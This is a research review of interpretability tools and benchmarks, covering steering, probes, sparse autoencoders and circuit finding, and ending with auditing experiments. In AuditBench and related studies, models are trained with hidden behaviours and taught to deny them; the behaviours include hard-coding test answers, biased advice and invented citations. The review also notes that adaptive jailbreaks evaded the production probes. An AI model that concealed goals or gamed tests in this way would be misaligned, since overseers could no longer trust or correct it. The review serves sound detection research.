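One vLLM-Lens batch can contain a steered request, a request that feeds a probe and an ordinary one. Auditors previously tended to generate answers in vLLM and then load the model again in Hugging Face Transformers to study its activations. vLLM-Lens also works with Inspect, the Institute's framework for evaluating models.

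For their main benchmark, the developers generated 1,000 completions from Alpaca prompts with OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, and recorded one layer of the residual stream for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. For the libraries without automatic batching, the developers started with batches of 512 prompts and halved the batch size until the run fitted in memory.

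vLLM-Lens was also about 20% slower than vLLM without any recording. vLLM alone must then have been roughly ten times as fast as Transformers, so the benchmark mostly measures the advantage of using a serving engine at all. The result for NNsight is odd, because its vLLM version came out slower than plain Transformers. The developers blame problems that NNsight's team was already fixing. In a provisional test, a development version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one graphics card and took 1.9 times as long on four.

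They also ran three lie-detection probes over 371 role-playing conversations, using machines with four H100 graphics cards each:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Graphics cards | Time (min:s) | Card-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 | 54 |
| GLM-5 | 745 | 20 | 5:43 | 114 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 | 71 |

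Testing three probes on a trillion-parameter model took little more than one card-hour, so computing time need not stop an auditor who has the hardware. The table includes no comparison with a rival library because NNsight's vLLM version ran out of memory on several machines, even with small models. Access to large models can matter for safety work. In 2026, Read and colleagues found evaluation gaming in GLM-5 and evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, but not in smaller models.

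The developers tested their own tool on the computer cluster they had used to optimise it, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured it in the speed comparison. They expect a larger advantage when different requests in a batch need different operations, but they didn't measure that. They compared against NNsight 0.6.3. The current release, 0.8.4, still has a vLLM wrapper but comes with no speed figures, so the present gap is unknown.

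vLLM-Lens also does less. It reaches only the residual stream, so it can't replace a single attention head, and a user who wants another hook has to edit the source code. Cooney recommends NNsight or TransformerLens to people who need more flexibility.

### Steering and monitoring live traffic

EasySteer, from Zhejiang University, also builds on vLLM but specialises in steering. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) used it to steer all 28 layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model while the model answered maths problems on one graphics card. With long answers, it produced 7,074 tokens a second, 10.8 times as many as pyreft and 22.3 times as many as repeng, two older steering libraries. Steering reduced vLLM's normal speed by 6.5% on long answers and 12.3% on short ones.

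Batching again explains most of EasySteer's speed advantage. When the libraries handled one long answer at a time, EasySteer was only about twice as fast as pyreft and 1.6 times as fast as repeng. Its low overhead also depends on the type of steering. Blum and colleagues found that EasySteer's fast mode kept up with OrigaMI when adding a single vector, but more complex interventions required a slower mode that cut throughput by up to 39%. The fast mode can't run probes or steering that depends on what the model is doing.

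A safety team may well want those features. One method that Blum and colleagues reproduced checks the activations at layer 12 for signs of a harmful request and adds a refusal vector at later layers only if it finds them. Across nine such methods and four models, OrigaMI reduced throughput by 1.84% on average. Operators can also switch a method on or off in microseconds, whereas changing one in ordinary vLLM requires a restart that takes at least 28 seconds. Blum and colleagues used random steering vectors for models that had no published ones, which is fine for measuring speed but doesn't show whether the steering works.

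Sparse autoencoders add much more overhead. Running one at a single layer raised the time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, and running them at five layers raised it by 13.5% to 42.8%. Five autoencoders also occupied 11.5 GB on each card serving Llama-3.1-70B, leaving room for about 35 simultaneous requests instead of 50. OrigaMI can free this memory when the operator switches the autoencoders off.

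The evidence for other plug-ins is weaker. Yu and colleagues tested vLLM Hook, citing version 0, on a server receiving one request a second. Even at that rate, the first token took 10 to 15 times as long as normal to arrive, because each hook stopped the model while it copied data. *vLLM Hook v1* argues that service providers need to change models while they are running, but such a delay would rule the plug-in out for most live services.

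glassbox, a plug-in from Red Hat AI, monitors attention. Serving engines never store the full table of attention scores, which has one entry for every pair of tokens. A post on the vLLM project's blog explains how glassbox measures properties of this table without building it. Before the softmax, the table S is the product of two thin matrices Q and Kᵀ, so the software can multiply it by a vector v in two cheap steps:

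S v = Q (Kᵀ v)

For 10,000 tokens and an attention head with vectors of 128 numbers, this takes about 2.6 million multiplications, whereas the full table would have 100 million entries to compute and store. The arithmetic is correct, but Red Hat's team has not yet published the slowdown on a real server or tested whether the measurements predict hallucinations. Its example command also turns off CUDA graphs, which probably slows the model while it generates answers.

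### Collecting billions of activations

Researchers can train sparse autoencoders on activations from existing text, which the model only has to read. Reading is much faster per token than writing because the model processes many tokens of a prompt at once but writes its answer one token at a time. The interpretability company Goodfire used this to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how its engineers modified SGLang to do so. They left out CUDA graphs, which mainly help with writing, and recorded the residual stream after the eight GPUs had combined their results. As in DMI-Lib, background processes moved the activations off the GPUs.

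Each machine with eight graphics cards processed 14,000 tokens a second. At that rate, ten machines process 3 billion tokens in six hours, using 480 card-hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach would have taken nearly a week on the same hardware. The activations from one layer filled about 33 terabytes after compression. The company then trained a sparse autoencoder on them and used its features to steer the model's chain of thought.

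Desai and colleagues report an even larger speed-up for the logit lens on models split across four graphics cards. With Llama-3.1-8B, they processed 500 tokens in 20 seconds, while LogitLens4LLMs, which they had rewritten to run on the same cards, took 833 seconds, about 41 times as long. But the rewritten tool runs the model again for every layer. Any library that captures all layers in one pass, as TransformerLens does with `run_with_cache`, would avoid most of that work.

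Their paper also contains errors that make the other figures hard to trust. The abstract gives a speed of 20 to 100 tokens a second, while the tables show about 17 to 28. One table's caption still has a note to replace dummy values with measured results. The steering results include layers 35 and 62 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only 32 layers. For Llama-3.1-70B, Desai and colleagues report that steering without extra runs of the model worked well at layer 35 and hardly at all at earlier layers. Someone planning to use the method should repeat that test first.

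### Cheaper trained lenses

The tuned lens needs a trained matrix for each layer, and these become enormous in large models. Llama-3.3-70B has vectors of 8,192 numbers, so each matrix has 67 million entries. OmniLens, which Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, present, replaces the full matrix with the product of two thin ones:

correction = I + (α/r) B A

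I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and α is a fixed scale. B has 8,192 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 8,192 columns. With r = 64, A and B together have about a million entries, 98.4% fewer than a full 8,192 × 8,192 matrix. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 lenses for this model, covering six points in each layer. Together, these lenses have 90.5% fewer parameters than a full tuned lens would need for one point per layer.

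The second saving is in memory during training, when the software compares each lens's prediction with the model's final prediction for every word in the vocabulary. On GPT-2, comparing only the 256 most likely words cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 GB and raised the error at the last layer from 0.043 to 0.054. This works badly at early layers. With the 512 most likely words, the average error in the first four layers rose from 1.02 to 1.63. Adding a random sample of the remaining words brought it down to 1.06, using 8.2 GB.

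The thin matrices lose some accuracy too. On GPT-2, the thin-matrix lens and a full lens agreed on the most likely next word 89% of the time at the last layer but only 57% at the first. Pettyjohn and colleagues also ran eight training steps on Llama-3.1-405B with 96 graphics cards, which showed that the code runs at that size but was too little training to produce useful lenses.

Placing lenses throughout a model lets users compare where a behaviour shows up with where they can change it. In an 8-billion-parameter model, Pettyjohn and colleagues used the lenses to look for toxic words at six kinds of location, then tried to remove the toxicity at each. The locations' ranking by visible toxicity was negatively correlated (−0.43) with their ranking by how much the changes reduced toxicity. The outputs of the feed-forward blocks showed the least toxicity, yet changing them reduced the model's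 toxicity the most. The inputs to those blocks looked highly toxic, and changing them made the model's text more toxic.

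## Controlled comparisons with simpler methods

A developer who wants a more cheerful chatbot can add a vector to its activations or write "be cheerful" in the system prompt. Writing the prompt takes a minute, works on closed models and requires no library. Many practitioners can also fine-tune a model on examples, and anyone who wants to catch harmful messages can train a text classifier or have a second language model read them. An interpretability library is worth using only if it works better than these methods, or works as well for less money.

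Researchers often test interpretability methods only against each other rather than against simpler methods, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". They would rather know whether steering with a sparse autoencoder improves a model's refusals more than a targeted prompt does, or more than LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small added matrices. They concede that for many lines of research there is not yet decisive evidence that the interpretability method works better.

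### Steering against prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison for steering in *AxBench*, using the pyvene library, which several of them had helped build. They tested two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, on 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for the Gemma Scope autoencoders, so each already had an SAE feature that was supposed to represent it. The other methods learned from 144 short examples per concept, half of them containing the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote that half for less than a cent per concept, and the Gemma model under test generated the other half by answering ordinary instructions.

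In the steering test, the model had to answer an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its reply. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method on five instructions and used the best one on five others. A language model then gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the three marks combined into a harmonic mean:

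overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply with marks of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. A fluent reply that keeps mentioning bridges but ignores the question scores 0. This scoring penalises steering that is strong enough to ruin the text.

The second test was detection, where each method had to tell passages that contain a concept from those that don't. Its score is the probability that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. These are averages over both models:

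| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning applied to activations | 0.741 | Not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | Not applicable | 0.914 |

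Prompting beat the autoencoder on 94.5% of the concepts, counting ties as half. Its lead over ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, was small on the 2-billion-parameter model. On the larger model, prompting's score rose from about 0.7 to 1.07, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 at one layer and 0.40 at the other. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, so prompting may become harder for steering to beat with each generation, although two models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

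Methods that read activations did much better at detection, and the simplest of them, difference of means, came first. But a classifier that only counts words, without using the model, scored within three points of it. Wu and colleagues say this classifier exploits statistical quirks of machine-written text, so the gap might be wider on real messages.

The linear probe was nearly the best method for detecting concepts but nearly the worst for getting the model to produce them. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick a better SAE feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

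AxBench tests a task few companies need, such as making a model mention a bridge in every reply. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoders' poor result to Neuronpedia's labels, which they note tend towards single words and miss more abstract ideas. AxBench is strong evidence about inserting topics, but weaker evidence about tone, honesty or refusals.

### Choosing better features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench often steered with the wrong kind of feature. Input features mainly respond to words in the input, while output features mainly promote words in the output. One input feature, at layer 8 of their model, activates on "primary". Strengthening it did nothing at first, then made the model write "school school school". Strengthening an output feature for hair, at layer 22, produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair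 was a mess.

Their output score separates the two kinds of feature with a single run of the model. They apply the logit lens to a feature's direction to see which words it should promote, then strengthen the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure whether those words become more likely. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers of Gemma-2-9B, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench had reported.

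Not all of this gain came from choosing features. Arad and colleagues had already scored 0.293 and 0.387 with unfiltered features, presumably because they applied the steering differently, so filtering improved the results by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose feature failed the test, and filtering doesn't help a developer who needs one of those concepts. Prompting still scored about twice as high as the filtered features, at 1.075 and 1.072.

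Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the machine-written labels with Stack Exchange tags. They ran posts from 11 forums through Gemma-2-9B and matched each feature to the tag, such as "baseball", that its activity predicted best. They tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

However, that LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also improved on the new tags, possibly because they were clearer to the model, and LoRA might have improved too if Jørgensen and Hansen had rerun it on them. They report that steering still did worse than prompting, and they describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production. They also found several replies that clearly contained the concept but that the judge scored 0, so some AxBench scores may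 be too low.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is a poor way to steer it, and that similar features near a probe's direction often work about as well. Each feature also needs its own steering strength, which takes many trial runs to find. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), Khan, Channawar and colleagues tried to predict which features would be difficult to steer from the SAE's weights alone. Crowding by similar features around a feature's direction was partly predictive, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value, but on Qwen3-8B it predicted only whether a feature would respond at all.

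The most useful 2026 result for practitioners comes from *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, which compares prompting and steering on personality, sentiment and language, with requests at three levels of detail. Steering matched or beat prompting at the least detailed level but fell further behind at each more detailed one, while prompting did about equally well at all three. Steering can presumably compete with prompting when the goal is a generally cheerful tone, but probably not when the reply should be cheerful about the product and apologetic about the delay.

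Prompting has become a common baseline in this literature. *RealControlBench* (October 2026), for example, compares it with six steering methods. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), most studies compare steering methods with each other or with prompts, and rarely with fine-tuning.

### Comparing autoencoders with each other

Developers have usually ranked SAEs by reconstruction error at a given number of active features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tests whether that ranking predicts how SAEs perform on other measures. The team trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly on Gemma-2-2B, and scored them on eight measures. Besides reconstruction, these cover how easily a language model can label the features, how well single features match known concepts, and whether a user can change one concept without disturbing others.

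One measure, spurious correlation removal, resembles a real repair task. A probe learns to recognise professions from biographies in which, for example, every doctor is a man, so it partly learns gender. The tester deletes the few SAE features most closely associated with gender and checks whether the probe gets better at recognising professions.

Reconstruction was a poor guide to overall performance. With fewer than 100 active features, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations best. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, reconstructed them slightly worse but scored best on five of the eight measures. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and labelling but worsened feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on some cases because a narrower feature fires on them instead. For example, a feature for words starting with S may fire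 on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. An auditor who relied on one feature to flag a behaviour could miss cases in the same unpredictable way.

The practical measures also had weaknesses. Gemma-2-2B had enough knowledge to be tested on only one of the available unlearning exams. Simpler methods beat the SAEs on several tasks, which Karvonen and colleagues kept for variety.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, which Chanin had also worked on. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores through training, and checked some of the tests against artificial data whose true features were known. Spurious correlation removal and a related test, targeted probe perturbation, failed. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell during training, as if training made the SAE worse. At one common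 setting, targeted probe perturbation scores also varied by 23% between runs that differed only in seed.

These are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs led. Karvonen and colleagues deleted 20 features, and the fault may be milder at that setting. Their ranking could still be right, but it has less support than it seemed to. The most reliable test, a version of concept matching that uses 113 datasets instead of five, was still poor at separating variants of one design. On nine of the 34 scores Chanin examined, a different one of the same four variants won in each of three training runs.

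Better reconstruction did not consistently come with better results on the other measures, some of which were themselves unreliable. A practitioner choosing between published SAEs learns more from a small test on their own task than from leaderboard rankings.

### Finding the parts responsible

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a separate benchmark for the patching tools. It compares methods on four tasks: working out which of two people a sentence refers to, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B.

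The first track tests methods for finding circuits, the small sets of connections between a model's parts that produce a behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, the software keeps its connections and replaces the activations on all others with those from a different prompt. It then computes the share of the original logit difference that remains, which is the recovered share used in activation patching. Mueller and colleagues repeat this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measure the average distance of the share from 1. A perfect method scores 0, and random circuits scored about 0.7.

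The best method overall was attribution patching with the gradient averaged over five points, as in integrated gradients. It scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the names task and 0.22 on the hardest science questions. Ordinary attribution patching was often close behind, and slightly better on those science questions, at 0.18.

Exact patching of each connection did surprisingly badly on one model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, where it scored 0.49 on the names task against 0.02 for the leading method (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. It also tests connections one at a time, and those results may not predict what happens when many change together. A developer who patches a shortlist exactly should therefore also test the surviving components as a group.

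The second track asks where a model stores a particular piece of information, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The tester swaps that information in from another prompt and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. For this variable in Gemma-2-2B, on the easier science questions, the average success rates across layers were:

| What the tester swaps | Success rate |
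|---|---|
| Directions found by distributed alignment search | 76% |
| Selected neurons | 63% |
| Selected SAE features | 54% |
| The whole vector | 43% |

Distributed alignment search learns its directions from labelled examples, so its lead is unsurprising. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is more informative, because Mueller and colleagues used the same supervised procedure to select both. Across the benchmark, SAE features were generally no better than neurons, whose activations are available without training anything.

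No method found a convincing "carry the one" variable for addition. Either the methods failed or the models don't add that way, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later open competition improved circuit-finding by combining several methods and discarding unstable components, and improved results on the second track by using nonlinear methods.

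MIB shows that researchers can now find the causally important parts of a model better than before. It doesn't test whether finding them helps anyone repair the model, and its tasks need only short answers, while deployed models write long ones.

### Probes against text classifiers

Monitoring is the most promising use for a library in these comparisons, but it has well-established alternatives. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, lets developers add ready-made checks to a model's inputs and outputs, and WildGuard classifies harmful text. Both work from text, so they can guard a closed model. A company can also have a language model judge every message, but a judge as capable as the model it monitors may double the cost.

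A probe can need much less compute because it reads activations the model has already computed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses probes on Llama-3.3-70B and combines them with monitors that need more compute. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes at Google DeepMind on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes read one middle layer to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to classify because defenders ask similar questions for good reasons.

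For comparison, they prompted three Gemini models to make the same judgement. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and more accurate than the smaller Flash Lite, at less than a ten-thousandth of the language models' cost. Eight alternative prompts did not significantly improve the language models' performance, so poor wording is less likely to explain the result.

Combining the probe with a language model in a cascade worked best. The probe lets through prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to the language model. Sending 8% of the prompts to Flash gave fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. One version of the cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

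Changed inputs were the main difficulty. Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts, because long ones raised the training cost more than tenfold, and ordinary probes then failed on long prompts. A simple probe averages its score over every token, and the average explains why. Suppose a harmful request is 50 tokens long and each scores 10, while every other token scores −1 and the cut-off is 0:

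- In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (500 − 50) / 100 = 4.5, and the probe flags it.
- In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is (500 − 9,950) / 10,000 ≈ −0.95, and the request gets through.

Taking the highest token score instead catches both, but a single stray token can then trigger an alarm. The selected probe takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. With plain averages, the harmful passage still scores 10, while a lone token scoring 8 among nine harmless tokens scoring −1 each gives (8 − 9) / 10 = −0.1 and triggers no alarm.

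The new designs handled long inputs, but performing well across different kinds of input also required varied training data. Multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks remained partly unsolved, and attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence succeeded about as often as before. Google DeepMind nevertheless used the findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

The compute figure may not hold outside Google because it includes the probe's small amount of arithmetic but not the work of reading the activations. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary PyTorch hooks slow a model considerably. A probe needs only one layer, so it should slow the model less than their recordings did, but a company serving an open-weight model would still need an efficient plug-in to approach Google's compute savings.

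Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with prompted language models, but not with a trained text classifier or a ready-made filter. Such baselines can be strong. In AxBench, counting words scored 0.914, against 0.940 for a probe. Anyone planning to replace an existing filter with a probe should test both on the same messages, including long and hostile ones.

### Is usefulness the right test?

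Researchers disagree about these results partly because they disagree about what interpretability is for. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for an approach they called pragmatic. As Orgad and colleagues describe it, researchers should work on specific problems rather than try to reverse-engineer whole models, and should use "proxy tasks", small measurable stand-ins for the real goal, to find out quickly what works. The Gemini study, on which Nanda also worked, fits this description well because it had a specific task, compared against a method from outside interpretability, and measured cost.

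David Bau defends curiosity-driven research by arguing that it is hard to know in advance which techniques will matter, and the field's history gives him some support. Mor Geva and colleagues' work describing feed-forward blocks as a memory would have failed any comparison with prompting, but it led to methods for editing facts. Research on induction heads, parts of a model that continue patterns seen earlier in the text, later influenced the design of the Mamba architecture.

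Orgad and colleagues don't expect every paper to be useful, but they reply that applications also test understanding, because a finding that changes a model's behaviour in a realistic setting is less likely to be an artefact of the method that produced it. The memory research fits this reply fairly well, since the editing experiments showed how much of the idea could be used in practice.

The history isn't enough to decide how much untested work to fund, because people remember the ideas that succeeded and nobody counts those that didn't. Proxy tasks can also mislead researchers. The SAE field spent years improving reconstruction, a quick, measurable proxy, but SAEBench showed that it was only loosely connected to other measures. Nanda's approach works only if researchers check that results on the small task predict results on the large one.

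Jørgensen and Hansen raise a different objection, that comparison with prompting is unfair because developers trained these models to follow prompts. Fairness is irrelevant to a company choosing a method, but the objection matters more to someone trying to understand a model. If strengthening a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model talk about baseball, the experiment supports the label, even though a prompt would have produced better sentences.

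Some questions also have no useful prompting baseline. Orgad and colleagues ask whether anyone could credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. A developer can ask the model, but a deceptive model's answer is weak evidence. The fair comparison is between interpretability tools and thorough behavioural testing, which AxBench, SAEBench and MIB don't make.

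## Auditing experiments

To compare interpretability tools with thorough behavioural testing, researchers need a model with a known fault. The simplest way to get one is to fine-tune a model to misbehave in one particular way and train it to deny this. They then give the model to an investigator who has a set of tools but doesn't know what the fault is. If the investigator finds the fault more often with a tool than without it, the tool helps. Researchers call the faulty model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use to study disease.

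In a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. But people can't repeat a search once they know what the fault is, so recent experiments use AI agents, which can start afresh hundreds of times.

### How AuditBench works

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant, PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version invents citations about AI safety, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

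Each behaviour was planted in two ways. Some models were trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about researchers who had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. Many of these models confessed to the behaviour when asked, so a second round of training taught them not to. One method, supervised fine-tuning, used only cleaned-up answers. The other, KTO, also used the confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it produced models that confessed less. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession gives 56 models.

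The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the model under test and write its system prompts. After 25,000 tokens of work it submits ten guesses, and another language model checks whether any describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times per model in each of 13 set-ups, one with ordinary chat alone and 12 that each add one tool.

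Three of the tools sample text without access to the model's internals. Prefilling starts the model's answer with words the agent picks. User sampling has the model write the next message as if it were the user. Text completion drops the chat format, so the model continues a piece of text. Each also has a version with supporting prompts, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results to the agent.

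| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with supporting prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with supporting prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with supporting prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without supporting prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The other white-box tools were a second steering vector, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the logit lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had only supervised training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same training against confessing, and they lowered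 success by 3 to 4 points on models with KTO training. Activation oracles and the second steering vector did best, each beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The SAE and the logit lens added little for any type of model.

Text completion's lead may partly reflect how the test models were trained. It found the behaviour in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents, presumably because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own fault will sometimes write another one. Few companies would train on such documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. AuditBench therefore shows that varied prompting beats reading activations on the easier models, and that none of the tools works well on the hardest.

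### From evidence to a correct guess

A tool can show the right evidence without helping the agent find the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often leave a good tool unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Agents that could prefill the model's response often used words the model would probably have written anyway. The supporting prompts helped because they took these choices away from the agent.

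Noisy tools can also lead an agent away from a search that was working. Steering towards honesty made models confess to misalignment they didn't have, and agents spent their effort investigating these false confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents without them, and in half of their runs they pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that other agents almost never raised.

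Finally, an agent may see the evidence and fail to draw the conclusion. One planted behaviour was to write code that passes impossible tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE showed a related active feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. The feature's relevance is easy to see for someone who knows the answer, but it is much harder to come up with the hypothesis from a long list of features.

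The lists were long even after heavy filtering. Sheshadri and colleagues prepared the SAE's output in three steps:

1. They ran the model on 50 fixed prompts and took the 50 most active features for each token at layer 50, using an SAE that Goodfire had published for Llama 3.3 70B.
2. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed features whose labels described syntax or other low-level properties.
3. Haiku scored how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme, and they discarded tokens that scored below 0.4. A lower cut-off let in too much noise, and a higher one removed too much.

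The activation oracle experiments used five descriptions of every token and also needed several rounds of filtering. The logit lens experiments used only tokens where the prediction at layer 50 differed sharply from the final one.

With its filter, the SAE helped agents find one behaviour, scepticism towards laws regulating AI. They found it in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE, compared with 1 of 16 with ordinary chat. However, they found it in 15 of 16 with either prefilling or text completion with supporting prompts. The result may also overstate the SAE's usefulness, because the model was one of 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools. None of the 12 had KTO training, which may partly explain why the white-box tools did badly on models that did.

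### Does the model organism resemble a real model?

Training can also damage a model in ways that distort the experiment. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of their agents' transcripts, they found the model had often continued past its own answer and invented the user's reply. This happened because about 11% of the examples in the KTO training data mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's. They fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment.

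Planting a behaviour in a model often causes wider damage, according to Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They argue that a model organism should show the planted behaviour, keep the original model's abilities, and produce normal-looking text and activations. They tested 80 published models that an earlier project, Pando, had trained to follow a hidden rule when recommending cars. The models' chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original's, and another model could easily tell their written reasoning from the original's. Wang and colleagues then retrained them with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens improved most at revealing the rule in the models that recovered the most ability, so a damaged model organism can make a tool look worse than it is.

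They recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, and moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

The model keeps all of the planted change at q = 1 and none of it at q = 0. In a model trained to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and medical accuracy rose towards that of the original model as q fell.

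This model belonged to a new set of 163 models based on Llama-3.1-8B, each with one of three biases in medical questions. The other two biases were diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women and prescribing low doses to Asian patients. An AI agent saw ten of a model's answers, questioned the model further and described any bias it suspected. A judge scored the description from 1 to 5. In some runs the agent could also use honesty steering, an SAE or the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens is related to the logit lens and estimates which words an activation will make more likely by the final layer.

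Wang and colleagues only partly reproduced AuditBench's gap. All three tools helped agents find the racial bias, so agents could evidently use the tools' output. On the age bias, steering lowered the average score by 0.21. In a test of one age-biased model, the case described a patient taking valproic acid, and the steered answer mentioned lithium, which was not in the case. The agent decided that the model had a shortcut from bipolar disorder to lithium, spent a whole run on that idea and never tested age, the same kind of distraction as in AuditBench. Agents also stopped early, and those without extra tools used an average of 3.4 of their 15 turns.

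Agents found racial bias most easily, and the models also wrote about it most openly. When a model gave a biased answer, its written reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time, sex 44% and age 9%. The tools helped most with race, even though an auditor could often have found that bias by reading the model's explanation. They did not help with age, where an auditor would need them most.

The hidden bias wasn't always easier to see in more realistic models. Among the models with the gender bias, the Jacobian lens showed less of it in those with better chat quality. Wang and colleagues note that all these links are correlations, so realism itself may not have caused the differences.

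### Agents that explain circuits

AuditBench has known correct answers because its developers planted the behaviours. Other interpretability agents explain how an ordinary model performs a task, and researchers usually evaluate their explanations by comparing them with published human ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can be unreliable.

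Researchers gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns through TransformerLens, and asked it to explain the components of six circuits that people had already analysed. The agent designed its own experiments, averaging 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones. A simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of results to interpret in one go also agreed fairly well, so by this measure the agent's experiments added nothing.

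Haklay and colleagues found several problems with the measure. When asked directly, Claude could recite one of the circuits from memory, including the layer and number of each attention head, though it never mentioned recognising the task during the experiment. To test whether Claude was relying on memory, they mixed the tool results with scrambled ones. Scores fell sharply once more than about 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so memory can't fully explain the scores, but less scrambling barely affected them.

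The published answers also had faults. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but it gave that token the most attention in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts. An agent that reported this correctly would lose marks for contradicting the published answer.

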